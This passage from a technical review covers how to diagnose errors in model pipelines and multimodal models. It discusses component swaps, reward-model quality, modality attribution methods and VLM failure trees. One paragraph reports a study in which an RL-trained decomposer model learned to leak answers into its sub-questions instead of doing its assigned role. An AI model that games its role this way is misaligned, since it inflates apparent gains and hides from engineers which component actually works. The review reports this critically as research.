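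No single score could have ranked the two versions correctly for both cars and pedestrians. For cars, it is fair to say that the new version was never an improvement and that the team chose the wrong upstream test. But a test that favoured the old version would have been wrong for the pedestrian detectors trained on nearby people, which did better with the new one.

### Every component passes its own test

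If separate teams maintained this system, the disparity team would see its test score improve. The car team, having changed nothing, would get the same score as before if it tested its detector on stored point clouds from the old disparity model. The regression would appear only when somebody retrained the detector on the new output and tested the whole chain, and it would show up in the detector's score. An engineer who started there would look for a fault in a component that nobody had changed.

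Putting the old upstream model back would show that the update triggered the drop, but not why. To find the cause, the engineer could give the detector more training data, which should help if the problem is estimation error, or try a more flexible detector, which should help if it is approximation error. If neither helps, upstream error becomes more likely. These results are only indications, since nobody can compute the best possible detector for a real system. Wu and colleagues leave diagnostic tools to future work.

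The results also limit what a team can learn from component fixes with perfect corrections. Point-RCNN's score for cars rose from 39.91 to 68.06 when it received the true disparities, which correctly identifies disparity estimation as a bottleneck. Yet a real improvement in disparity estimation lowered the score. Similarly, a new captioning detector that gets halfway to the workers' corrected word lists might bring half of their gain, or it might cause a loss.

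### Swapping encoders and language models

The closest match in a VLM comes from Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026), in *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*. They trained small VLMs with one of two image encoders, OpenAI's CLIP or the larger DFN-CLIP, which is better at recognising objects. Some of the VLMs went straight to fine-tuning on instructions, while others first had connector pretraining on image captions. The table gives the VLMs' average scores on three general tests of answering questions about images.

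| Language model (7B) | No pretraining, CLIP → DFN-CLIP | Pretraining on web captions, CLIP → DFN-CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 39.3 → 38.2 | 41.2 → 41.4 |
| Qwen2 | 48.6 → 46.0 | 48.3 → 49.5 |
| Qwen2-Instruct | 48.4 → 43.4 | 49.9 → 50.9 |

Without pretraining, the better encoder lowered the general score by an average of 2.5 points. The score fell for every language model, including a fourth, Llama 2. The average score for telling similar species, breeds and dishes apart rose by 2.8 points. Each VLM trained with its new encoder before the test, so the drop in the general score fits the definition of a self-defeating improvement. With pretraining, the effect disappeared. Since the architecture was the same in both cases, the likely cause is estimation error, meaning that the model could represent a better solution but fine-tuning alone didn't find it. The models are modest by current standards,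 and Ghosh and colleagues were limited to fewer than a million pretraining examples, so the result may not carry over to VLMs that train on far more data.

For language-model agents, most of the evidence comes from swapping one model for another without adapting the rest of the system. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy et al., 2025) tested agents on scientific research tasks and found that GPT-5 lowered the scores of several specialised agents. It also tested two general agents: ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and using tools, and Smolagents Coder, which acts by writing code.

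| Agent and tasks | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, coding and execution | 46.2 | 55.0 |
| Smolagents Coder, coding and execution | 39.6 | 30.9 |
| ReAct, complete research projects | 45.7 | 36.1 |
| Smolagents Coder, complete research projects | 41.5 | 46.5 |

On the coding tasks, the same swap helped one agent by about nine points and hurt the other by about as much. The 95% margins of error on these scores range from 4 to 8 points, so each change alone is uncertain, but the difference between the two agents is hard to attribute to chance. Bragg and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have tuned GPT-5 for ReAct-style work. That doesn't explain the complete research projects, where ReAct lost points and Smolagents Coder gained some. How well a model suits an agent also seems to depend on the task.

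Other results are more reassuring. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) adapted a harness (the prompts, tools and control code around a language model) to a weak Qwen model, which raised the model's success rate from 29.2% to 78.0%. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also did better in this harness than in the basic one, with 93.6% against 84.4%. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) assumes that better modules make a better system "in many cases", so its method gives each module the model that does best at that module's task. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that the best harness changed from one model to the next, with differences from −14 to +9 points, but eight of the twelve differences on its larger task set were within 5 points. In one case, the second of two runs of the same setup would, on its own, have looked like an effect of the harness.

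The upstream model can also be one used only during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model scores a language model's answers, and the language model is trained to score higher. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, or how often it ranks two answers correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a language model more slowly than an inaccurate one. If it scores a good answer 0.51 and a bad one 0.50, the ranking is right, but the language model has almost nothing to learn from. Their lower bound on training time grows as the variance of the rewards shrinks, and doubles when the variance falls to an eighth of its original value.

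The proof that compares accurate and inaccurate reward models uses a simplified language model, but experiments with real language models of up to 8 billion parameters gave consistent results. In some experiments, a substitute reward model worked better than the true reward. Razin and colleagues also show that a reward model can work well for one language model and barely change another, so testing the reward model alone can't show whether it is good.

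### Remedies and their costs

Wu and colleagues tested only one remedy, removing distant pedestrians from the training data, and the results were mixed. Frustum PointNet's score rose from 43.02 with the old upstream model and all the data to 46.14 with the new model and the reduced data. With the same two changes, Point-RCNN's score fell slightly, from 34.42 to 34.20. A detector that has never trained on distant pedestrians may also be worse at finding them, which this test would not show.

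They propose making interfaces stricter, for example by calibrating a classifier so that its answers are right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. *Route, Communicate, and Reason* (2026) provides evidence for this from a team of agents in which learned gates decide which agents to use. When the researchers swapped a model without adjusting its confidence scores to the scale the gates use, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 60.1% and did not recover within 20 questions. With the adjustment, accuracy took nine questions to recover after the hardest swap. But calibration only corrects the scale of an output and can't restore missing information, such as the difference between a warm vial and a good one.

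Most teams that use commercial language models can't retrain them and must adapt prompts and code instead. They may also have little choice about when to do this. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, found that four in five migrations away from retired models happened after the model had stopped answering. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio needed a couple of months for its first migration, and a couple of weeks once it had a fixed procedure of running tests, rewriting the failing prompts and testing again. *MuninAI* (2026) describes an agent system for research groups and a test suite that takes one night to run for each new model. The tests revealed two defects in the system and one in the evaluation code, none of which would have been visible from accuracy alone.

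As with captions, such tests need to compare individual answers. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) examined replacements of commercial models on several benchmarks and found both reliable improvements and reliable regressions in all nine comparisons. The size of a regression can also depend on how strictly answers are scored. On an instruction-following test, one replacement lost 3.9 points under strict scoring and 0.04 under loose scoring. A program that parses the model's output is likely to be as strict as the stricter scoring, while a human reader might not notice any change.

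Training the models together is a more thorough remedy, because the upstream model then learns from the downstream model's mistakes. In *Perception Encoder* (2025), image encoders trained with a language model generally did better inside VLMs than those trained without one. The paper's own encoder, trained with a Llama model, also worked well with a Qwen model, so the benefit isn't necessarily limited to the language model used in training. However, Wu and colleagues warn that joint training may be technically impossible, and that several downstream tasks may require conflicting changes to the upstream model.

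Training a chain of models together can also make later faults harder to locate. In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) used reinforcement learning to train whole chains of language models for correct final answers. In one chain, the first model was supposed to split a question into smaller questions for a second model to solve, but it learned to put the answer into the smaller questions. Adding a penalty that kept the first model to its assigned role removed 86% of the apparent gain from training. Without the penalty, final accuracy improved, but an engineer who replaced the second model would have learned little about how well it solved problems, because the first model was already giving it the answers.

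## Which modality caused the error when several are fused

An engineer who suspects one model in a chain can replace its output and rerun the rest. But a single model that takes in words, voice and face together has no readable intermediate output to replace. Emotion recognition is a useful example because the three inputs often suggest different emotions.

*EmoRouter* (2026) describes a clip in which a speaker says "Oh, my baby!" while crying. From the words alone, Qwen3-Omni-30B, a model that accepts text, sound and video, confidently answered joy. When the video was added, it answered sadness, which matches the dataset's label. In a second clip, the model answered "neutral" from the words, "sad" once the voice was added, and "happy", the labelled emotion, once the speaker's smile was added. The words in the first clip and the voice in the second were still in the input when the model answered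 correctly, so they led to those errors only when the face was missing.

### A separate judgement from each modality

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *When One Modality Sabotages the Others*, introduced the term modality sabotage for a confident error from one modality that overrides the evidence from the others. To find such cases, they first turn each video clip into three pieces of text:

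- For the words, the speech recogniser Whisper transcribes the audio.
- For the voice, the audio model Qwen-Audio describes pitch, loudness, tempo and voice quality. Its prompt forbids it to use the words or to name an emotion.
- For the face, the program OpenFace picks the frame with the strongest facial movement, and GPT-4 Vision describes the visible expression, posture and surroundings.

A language model then judges each of the three texts separately and all three together. Zhang and colleagues call the model in each of these four roles an agent. Each agent $m$ lists possible emotions $y$, each with a confidence $S_m(y)$ between 1 and 100. The method adds up the confidences for each emotion and takes the emotion with the highest total as the final answer $\hat y$.

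Let $y_m$ be the agent's top emotion and $y^*$ the correct one. The agent is a potential saboteur if

$$\frac{S_m(y_m)}{\sum_{y}S_m(y)}\ge 0.70\quad\text{and}\quad y_m\ne y^*$$

It is a successful saboteur if the final answer is also $y_m$. The formula uses shares, so an agent that names a single emotion with a confidence of 10 counts as fully confident, while one that gives 80 to joy and 60 to surprise does not. The paper's results caption gives a threshold of 70, which may refer to raw confidence instead.

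Even a successful saboteur may not have caused the error, as a made-up example shows. The speaker is angry, and the agents give these confidences:

| Agent | Joy | Anger |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 90 | 0 |
| Voice | 0 | 50 |
| Face | 0 | 30 |
| All three together | 85 | 0 |
| Total | 175 | 80 |

The first and last agents are both successful saboteurs, but joy still wins if only one of them is removed, by 85 to 80 or by 90 to 80. Anger wins only if both are removed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that several agents may support the same wrong emotion, so they concentrate on potential sabotage, which counts confident mistakes whether or not the final answer followed them.

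The tests used three collections of labelled clips: MER, MELD (sitcom-style scenes) and IEMOCAP (acted conversations between two seated people). The table compares the accuracy of a single judgement from all three texts with the accuracy of the four agents' total.

| Clips and language model | Single judgement | Total of four agents | Correct emotion among the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| MER, GPT-5-nano | 38% | 33% | 97% |
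| MER, GPT-4o-mini | 35% | 23% | 85% |
| MELD, GPT-5-nano | 27% | 36% | 92% |
| MELD, GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 45% | 90% |
| IEMOCAP, GPT-5-nano | 28% | 29% | 76% |
| IEMOCAP, GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 24% | 72% |

Zhang and colleagues take the last column as evidence that the correct emotion often remains a candidate despite sabotage. This evidence is weaker than it looks. MELD has only seven emotions, so five random picks would include the correct one 71% of the time.

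With GPT-5-nano, the voice was the main source of error, and the words contributed most to correct answers. Each agent also rated the quality of its own input, but giving more weight to agents with better ratings did not help, and in one case it lowered accuracy by eight points. A model's rating of its own input is therefore not much use for identifying which modality caused an error.

The finding about the voice could come from a wrong description or a wrong judgement, and this method can't tell which, because the agent received only Qwen-Audio's description of the voice. A larger limitation is that the researchers added the fusion step themselves, as a simple sum in which each agent's contribution is the same whatever the others answer. A model that fuses the modalities internally may work quite differently.

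### When neither modality has a share of its own

Suppose the speaker's words are either friendly (+1) or hostile (−1), and the voice is either sincere (+1) or ironic (−1). The speaker's real attitude is the product of the two.

| Words | Voice | Attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly, +1 | Sincere, +1 | Friendly, +1 |
| Friendly, +1 | Ironic, −1 | Hostile, −1 |
| Hostile, −1 | Sincere, +1 | Hostile, −1 |
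| Hostile, −1 | Ironic, −1 | Friendly, +1 |

This is the exclusive-or function from logic, in which the output depends only on whether the two inputs are the same or different. If the four combinations are equally common, either the words or the voice alone will predict the attitude correctly 50% of the time, which is chance. Together they predict it perfectly. Someone who adds them one at a time will credit whichever comes second with all 50 percentage points of improvement.

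Blame is just as hard to divide between modalities. Suppose a speaker says friendly words in an ironic voice, and the model wrongly classifies the speaker as friendly. It may have mistaken the ironic voice for a sincere one, or it may have mistaken the friendly words for hostile ones, which an ironic voice would turn into friendly teasing. Either mistake alone produces the wrong answer, but a model that makes both gets the answer right. In a chain of components, an engineer could read what each one had concluded about its input. A fused model may never form a separate conclusion about the voice, in which case there is no fact about whether it misread the voice or the words.

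### Keeping only the additive part

How much a real model depends on such combinations is measurable. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, propose a method called EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive function projection). A model is additive if its score is one number that depends only on the text plus another that depends only on the image. Given a trained model $f$ and a test set with $N$ pairs of texts $t_i$ and images $v_i$, EMAP computes the closest additive approximation:

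$$\hat f(t_i,v_i)=\frac1N\sum_{j}f(t_i,v_j)+\frac1N\sum_{j}f(t_j,v_i)-\frac1{N^2}\sum_{j,k}f(t_j,v_k)$$

The first term is the average score of this text with every image in the test set, and the second is the average score of this image with every text. The third, the average over all $N^2$ combinations, is subtracted because the first two terms both include it. The full model's accuracy minus that of $\hat f$ is what the model gains from combining the modalities.

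In the exclusive-or case, friendly words score +1 with a sincere voice and −1 with an ironic one, so their average, the first term, is 0. An ironic voice scores −1 with friendly words and +1 with hostile ones, so the second term is also 0, as is the overall average. The other three combinations work the same way, so EMAP returns 0 for every input and accuracy falls from 100% to chance. Additive models can represent 14 of the 16 possible functions from two yes-or-no inputs to a yes-or-no output, all except exclusive-or and its opposite.

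Hessel and Lee first checked EMAP on an artificial task with the same multiplicative structure, where a neural network's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 53.8%. They then applied it to LXMERT, an early vision-language model. On VQA 2.0, a set of questions about images designed to require both modalities, LXMERT's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5%. Always giving the most common answer would score 23.4%.

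On six of seven tasks with social media posts, however, removing the combinations made almost no difference. On one set of Twitter posts, for example, a model that could combine image and text judged sentiment with 80.9% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for an additive one. The better model's EMAP still scored 80.7%, so nearly all of the gain came from something other than the combinations.

The result also depends on the test set. If 90% of the speakers in the exclusive-or example are sincere and half of the words are friendly, the average voice is +0.8, and EMAP returns 0.8 times the value of the words. An engineer would conclude that the words alone are enough for 90% accuracy, though the model is unchanged and still multiplies the two inputs.

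The engineer can compare the model's answer with EMAP's on a single input. If the model is wrong and EMAP is right, the way the model combined the modalities turned a right answer into a wrong one. Hessel and Lee allow this use but caution that it is difficult to draw conclusions from individual cases. Even when the comparison works, it traces the error to the combination rather than to either modality.

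### How Shapley scores divide the same case

A common measure of a modality's importance is the drop in accuracy when it is missing. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, point out that this fails for wrong answers. If the model is wrong with the image and still wrong without it, the drop is zero, although the model may have relied on the image and misinterpreted it. Their measure uses the model's output score instead, whether the answer is right or wrong. It computes a Shapley value $\phi_j$ for each word and each image patch, and defines the share of the text as

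$$\text{T-SHAP}=\frac{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|\phi_j|}{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|\phi_j|+\sum_{j\in\text{image}}|\phi_j|}$$

MM-SHAP attributes the remaining share to the image. Computing Shapley values requires the model's output with parts of the input missing, but the model always needs some input, so MM-SHAP replaces missing words with a mask symbol and missing image patches with black.

In the exclusive-or example, this choice of stand-in decides the result. Take the speaker with friendly words and an ironic voice, for whom the correct output is −1, and treat each modality as one part:

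| Stand-in for a missing input | Share of the words | Share of the voice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (neither) | 50% | 50% |
| +1 (friendly, sincere) | 0% | 100% |
| −1 (hostile, ironic) | 100% | 0% |

With 0 as the stand-in, the product is 0 unless both inputs are present, so the Shapley value splits the −1 equally. A model that averaged the two inputs would also get 50% and 50%, so equal shares again don't show whether the inputs interact. With +1 as the stand-in, the voice gets the whole share, because replacing the ironic voice with a sincere one changes the output, while the friendly words already equal their stand-in. With −1, the words get the whole share instead, because the ironic voice already equals its stand-in.

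*Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the equal split by reporting the interaction as a third number. Its formula correctly assigns the whole output to the interaction when the stand-in is 0, but gives an interaction of zero with either of the other two stand-ins. Reporting the interaction separately is therefore an improvement, but the result still depends on the stand-in.

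A real model has probably never had an input like the neutral stand-in. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that tends to answer "dog" for any image with many random black pixels. The Shapley values for a photograph of a dog would then partly reflect how the classifier reacts to blacked-out pixels. In an artificial test with known correct explanations, *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) found that a quarter of the explanations were wrong when the method used such unrealistic inputs with minimal noise, and two thirds at a higher noise level. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) shows that restricting the method to realistic inputs can also mislead, because the explanations then depend too much on the distribution of the data.

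Hasić and colleagues tested several scores on classifiers whose behaviour they knew. Each input had one number in the image and another in the text. They trained one classifier to report only the image's number and another to report only the text's. MM-SHAP identified the right modality for 97% of the inputs to the text classifier, but for only 28% of those to the image classifier. Two methods that report the interaction between modalities separately, including the team's own, were right every time. MM-SHAP may have made errors because it adds up absolute values, so small random effects of many words can't cancel out.

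MM-SHAP may still be useful for comparing models. Parcalabescu and Frank found average text shares of 42% for LXMERT, 51% for CLIP and 56–62% for four versions of ALBEF on the same tests. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether such models favour text or images, and these figures suggest that the balance varies by model.

### MultiViz and a bug in the colours

A person may find an error more easily with several kinds of evidence than with one score. *MultiViz*, a visualisation tool by Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), divides the analysis of a multimodal model into four stages:

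1. Unimodal importance: which words, image regions or moments of sound affect the answer.
2. Cross-modal interactions: which parts of one modality affect the answer together with which parts of another. The tool finds them with a second derivative, which is zero everywhere for an additive model and 1 everywhere for the exclusive-or product.
3. Multimodal representations: what the features in the model's last hidden layer respond to, illustrated with parts of the current input and with other examples that activate the same feature.
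4. Multimodal prediction: how much weight each feature has in the final answer.

In the first user study, three people per setting tried to predict a model's answers to 20 inputs. For LXMERT's answers to questions about images, they were right 55% of the time with only the first stage and 82% with all four. For a model that judges sentiment from words, voice and face, they were right 72% and 100% of the time. These groups are very small, but their guesses could be checked against what the model actually predicted.

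In a study of the visualisation tool MultiViz, ten people sorted the mistakes of two models into failures to perceive one modality, failures to relate the modalities, and failures in the final prediction. Five used MultiViz, and the other five had no visualisations. On the mistakes of one model, LXMERT, average confidence was 4.2 out of 5 with the tool and 2.2 without it. Agreement between people was 0.60 with the tool and 0.14 without it, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The results for the other model were similar. People who used MultiViz were more confident and more consistent, but the study couldn't measure whether they were more accurate, because nobody knew the true category of each mistake. Five people who look at the same highlighted regions could easily agree on the same wrong explanation.

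In one real success, the tool helped find a bug in the popular Hugging Face version of LXMERT. Three people used it to examine the five features most active in the model's mistakes and noticed that two of the features concerned colour. The model was right in only 5.5% of the cases where either the correct answer or its own answer was "blue". Liang and colleagues then searched the source code and found that it swapped the red and blue channels when preparing images.

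They write that MultiViz isolated the bug at the prediction stage and ruled out perception. This seems wrong, because the fault occurred when the image was prepared, before the model processed anything. Swapping the channels turns orange into blue, so a model that answered "blue" for an orange object was arguably right about the picture it received. The tool correctly identified color as the subject of the errors, which was enough to start a successful search, but it placed the fault at the wrong stage.

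### When words, voice and face disagree

Most recent studies change the inputs and observe the answers. *When Audio and Video Mislead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that accept text, sound and video. Each model always received the correct transcript and up to ten earlier lines of the conversation. The study then added the real voice, the real voice and video, or a voice and video from an unrelated conversation in the same dataset. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

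| Clips and model | Words | Words and voice | All three | Wrong voice and video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELD, Qwen2.5-Omni | 61.9 | 63.2 | 62.8 | 58.2 |
| MELD, Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 36.6 | 40.7 | 36.6 | 33.0 |
| MELD, MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 43.1 | 43.4 | 44.5 | 41.6 |
| IEMOCAP, Qwen2.5-Omni | 49.8 | 51.4 | 50.4 | 45.4 |
| IEMOCAP, Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 46.3 | 50.5 | 49.2 | 43.0 |
| IEMOCAP, MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 45.1 | 48.6 | 47.8 | 46.0 |

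A modality can strongly influence a model's answers without improving them much. Adding the real voice and video to the words raised Qwen2.5-Omni's score on MELD by about one point, which could be chance. But replacing them with the wrong voice and video changed 19% of its answers, and 42% of Baichuan-Omni's on the same clips. Accuracy fell much less, because many of these changes were from one wrong emotion to another or from wrong to right.

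All three models scored lower on both datasets with the wrong recordings than with the right ones, but part of that loss comes from the absence of useful evidence. To show that the wrong recordings also do harm of their own, the score has to fall below the score for words alone. Qwen2.5-Omni's score fell about four points below it on each dataset, but MiniCPM-o did slightly better on IEMOCAP with the wrong recordings than with none, though that result depends on how one counts the runs that produced no valid answer. The wrong audio also contained different words, so these figures don't isolate the effect of tone.

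The real voice raised accuracy in all six rows, and four of the gains were statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues had found that the voice did the most harm on two of the same datasets. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Zhang's voice agent had only a description of the tone, without the words, whereas Kim's models could use the tone together with the transcript. A modality that performs poorly alone may be valuable in combination, with exclusive-or as the extreme case, so its performance alone is weak evidence about its role in a fused model.

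Conflict between modalities seems to cause errors beyond those caused by the difficulty of the clips. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) found larger errors when the emotion in the words differed from the emotion in the voice, for acted, conversational and spontaneous speech. When models had only the transcripts, the relationship was inconsistent and even reversed between some models. If harder sentences explained the larger errors, the transcripts alone should have produced the same pattern.

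Which modality a model follows when they conflict is less predictable. *Benchmarking and Bridging Emotion Conflicts for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (2025) reports that models rely too much on the audio when it conflicts with the video. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) gave models mismatched images and captions, such as a photograph of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat", and asked either what the image showed or what the caption said. Models often reported the same modality whichever one the question was about, but the favoured modality varied between models.

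The modality a model favours can also change from one input to the next. According to *When Modalities Conflict* (2025), a model tends to follow the modality it is less uncertain about, and its general preference for text or images shows when the two are equally easy. In *C³PO* (2026), a test with sound, images and text, the dominant influence varied widely with the type of question. Text or prior expectations dominated in 67% of cases for questions about misattributed causes, but in only 17% for questions about mismatched background sounds, where audio dominated in 52%. A model's average preference is therefore a poor guide to what caused a particular error.

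### From a modality score to one particular error

The component fixes in the captioning system worked because a wrong word list could be replaced with a correct one. The words "Oh, my baby!" and the crying face can't be corrected this way, because both are real parts of what happened. Removing or replacing either one measures how much the answer depends on it, but not whether the model handled it badly.

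A score of 80% for the voice on a wrong answer, for instance, could have several explanations. The recording may be noisy, or the model may have mistaken an anxious tone for an angry one. The model may also have recognised the tone correctly but given it too much weight compared with the face. Or the label may be questionable, since it records someone's judgement of what the speaker felt. Each problem needs a different fix, but the score alone can't distinguish between them.

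The scores don't reliably distinguish wrong answers from right ones either. When Parcalabescu and Frank moved from captions with small numbers to a harder counting test, LXMERT's accuracy fell from 69% to 43%, while its average text share hardly changed, from 47.3% to 46.4%. They see this stability as an advantage because the score is meant to measure something other than accuracy. For someone investigating errors, though, it means a model can make many more mistakes without any visible change in how much it relies on each modality.

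A modality with a low score may still have contributed to the error. If the words and the voice both suggest joy, replacing only one may leave the wrong answer unchanged, as with the two saboteurs in the table of agents. As with component fixes, an engineer would also have to test combinations, using several replacements for each so that the result doesn't depend on any one replacement. These tests would show which inputs the wrong answer depends on, but not what the model should have done with them.

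A score is more useful as a reason to look more closely. Hasić and colleagues trained a classifier on chest X-rays and reports, and planted a hospital marker in some of the images as a false clue for "abnormal". On ordinary inputs, the text had an average share of 72%. When the classifier followed the marker, the image had a share of 78%. In a small test, this unusual pattern flagged every such case without a false alarm. Their method also searches for small edits that change the answer. In one case, deleting the marker changed "abnormal" to "normal", while editing the report made no difference. This edit, not the score, identified the cause. The method can miss a false clue that is common in the reference data, because relying on it then looks normal. It can also flag legitimate cases, since an X-ray can be decisive for good medical reasons.

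## Failing to see, to know, or to use what was seen

When a VLM gives a wrong answer that depends heavily on the image, it may have misread the image, read it correctly but lacked a fact, or read it correctly and still answered with what is usually true. Two protocols try to separate these cases with behavioural tests, which use extra questions or altered inputs to help find the failing step without looking inside the model. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev et al., 2026) studies questions that need knowledge from outside the image. *See, Think, Use* (Ding, Qi et al., 2026) mostly studies questions whose answer is in the image.

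### A moth and a palace

One of Vo's examples is a photograph of a pale tussock moth with the question "What area is this insect native to?" The VLM answered the east coast of North America, but the moth is native to Asia and Europe. To find out what went wrong, the researchers use a decision tree with four checks:

1. Does the model recognise the moth? They ask whether the picture shows a pale tussock moth, then ask the same about three other insects. The model must answer yes to the correct name and no to the other three. If it doesn't, the label is "unknown entity".
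2. Was the image too poor? This applies to pictures that the model recognises when they are clear but not when they are degraded.
3. Is the answer to the original question right? If the model recognises the moth and answers correctly, the case is a success.
4. Does naming the moth help? After a wrong answer, they put the name into the question and leave the photograph in place. If the model now answers correctly, the label is "unrecallable fact", meaning that the model could give the fact for the name but not for the picture. If it is still wrong, the label is "unknown fact". They are called unrecalled and missing facts below.

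The model answered yes to the moth's name, so this case continues to the factual checks. In another example, a VLM placed a palace complex in Beijing. When asked whether it was Mukden Palace, which is in Shenyang, the model answered no and identified it as the Forbidden City, so that case ends at the first check.

A model that answers yes or no at random passes the recognition check once in 16 attempts, and a model that always says yes never passes. But the wrong names come from the same broad group, such as insects, and may not include any similar species. A model could accept the moth's name and reject a grasshopper's even if it can't tell one tussock moth from another. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass while its idea of the entity is too coarse for the factual question. If the model mistook the moth for an American relative, its recognition error would be mislabeled as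 a "missing fact".

The order of the checks also affects the labels. The question was which country the palace is in, and both palaces are in China. A model could confuse the two palaces and still name the right country, but the tree would label the case "unknown entity" because it checks recognition first. If a model neither recognises an animal nor knows the fact about it, the tree records only the failure to recognise it.

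### Most errors came after recognition

Vo and colleagues tested four open-weight VLMs with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. They used 2,116 questions about plant and animal species from iNaturalist, and 4,863 questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings from PopVQA. The table gives the range across the four models, excluding results on the degraded images.

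| Outcome | iNaturalist | PopVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Missing fact | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |
| Unrecalled fact | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Right answer | up to 20.8% | up to 34.9% |

Missing facts were usually the largest group. If the labels are roughly right, a better image encoder alone would not fix most of these errors. For the unrecalled facts, studies of model internals suggest that the VLM identifies the entity too late to retrieve the facts it has stored about it.

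The success rates are low partly because the researchers removed every question that any of the four models could still answer when a white canvas replaced the image. This makes sense for studying how models use images, but it means the shares don't describe how often each failure occurs in ordinary use.

### Predicting the failure before the answer

The decision tree needs the correct name and answer, which nobody has when a user sends a new photograph. Vo and colleagues therefore trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states, to predict the result of each check before the model starts to answer. They scored the probes by the area under the precision–recall curve, multiplied by 100. A perfect probe scores 100, and random guessing scores about the percentage of positive cases, so the chance score differs between checks. The table gives the average over the four models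 for the best type of probe.

| What the probe predicts | Best probe | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised or not | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Degraded image or unknown entity | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Right or wrong answer after recognition | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Missing or unrecalled fact | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The probes predicted recognition and answer success well above chance, but the score for degraded images is less impressive than it looks. The photographs in the two datasets are mostly clear, so Vo and colleagues created this category by adding blur, noise and compression to images that a model recognised until it no longer did. A probe that only detects blur would therefore separate these images from the clear ones in the other class. The researchers caution that the result doesn't solve naturally occurring visual failures, such as odd angles or hidden objects.

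The probes barely separated missing facts from unrecalled ones, and Vo and colleagues call the signal weak. The published chance level makes it hard to say how weak. A level of 49.8 implies two classes of about equal size, but in the outcome shares above, unrecalled facts are only about a sixth to a third of the two classes together. Another type of probe averaged 33.2 on this check, which is close to the lowest possible score for equal classes. If chance is really nearer 30, the best probe learned something useful. If it is 49.8, the probe learned almost nothing. (The row for degraded images has the opposite problem, since the researchers made those classes equal, which should put chance at 50.)

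### Large repair gains without a control

Vo and colleagues then used the predictions to choose a repair for each question. GPT-5 carried out the repair, and the original VLM answered again:

- For a degraded image, GPT-5 generated a clearer version.
- For an unknown entity, GPT-5 looked at the picture, named the entity and described it briefly.
- For an unrecalled fact, the VLM named the entity itself, and GPT-5 rewrote the question to include that name.
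- For a missing fact, the VLM named the entity, and GPT-5 supplied one to three facts relevant to the question.

Accuracy rose by 30.8 to 39.3 percentage points in all eight combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen3-VL on iNaturalist, it rose from 6.3% to 45.6%. In most settings, most of the gain came from the cases treated as missing facts.

That is also where GPT-5 helped most directly. For the question about the moth, a relevant fact is where the moth lives, which is the answer, so the VLM would only need to copy it from its prompt. The experiment shows that a weaker model answers better with help from a stronger one, but not that the diagnosis was useful. To show that, the researchers would have needed a control that assigned the same repairs at random or gave every question the same repair. They report only accuracy before and after the repairs.

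A made-up example shows how little the routing might matter. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, 70 because of missing facts and 30 because of unrecalled ones. Supplying facts corrects 40% of either kind, while putting the name into the question corrects half of the unrecalled ones and none of the others. Supplying facts for every question would correct 40 answers. Perfect routing would correct 43, made up of 28 with missing facts and 15 with unrecalled ones. A before-and-after comparison would show a gain of 43 answers, but only three of them would be due to the diagnosis.

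The real contribution could be larger. The repair for unrecalled facts also contributed to the gains without adding outside facts, which suggests that naming the entity sometimes helps by itself. But naming it might help on other questions too, and only a control could show whether the probes selected the right questions. Since the probes could barely distinguish missing facts from unrecalled ones, the large gains probably don't depend much on making that distinction correctly.

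### Boxes, descriptions and pairs of images

Ding and colleagues test three steps, which they call seeing, thinking and using. Their protocol requires only that the model accept images and text, so it also works for commercial models whose internal states are not available.

The box test measures seeing by having the model draw a box around every instance of the object. For a question about a single object, the box must overlap the object's true position well enough, and if the object is absent, the model must not draw a box. For a counting question, the number of boxes must match the true count. Ding and colleagues prefer boxes to a stated number because a model can give a number from memory, but a box must mark a specific place in the image.

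The text-replacement test measures a model's reasoning by replacing the image with a correct written description and keeping the question the same. If the model still fails, better vision probably wouldn't have helped. In a second version, the model writes the description itself and then answers from it.

Together with the final answer, the two tests give five outcomes:

| Boxes | Answer from the text | Final answer | Outcome |
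|---|---|---|---|
| Right | – | Right | Genuine |
| Wrong | – | Right | Right without seeing |
| Wrong | – | Wrong | See error |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Think error |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Seen but not used |

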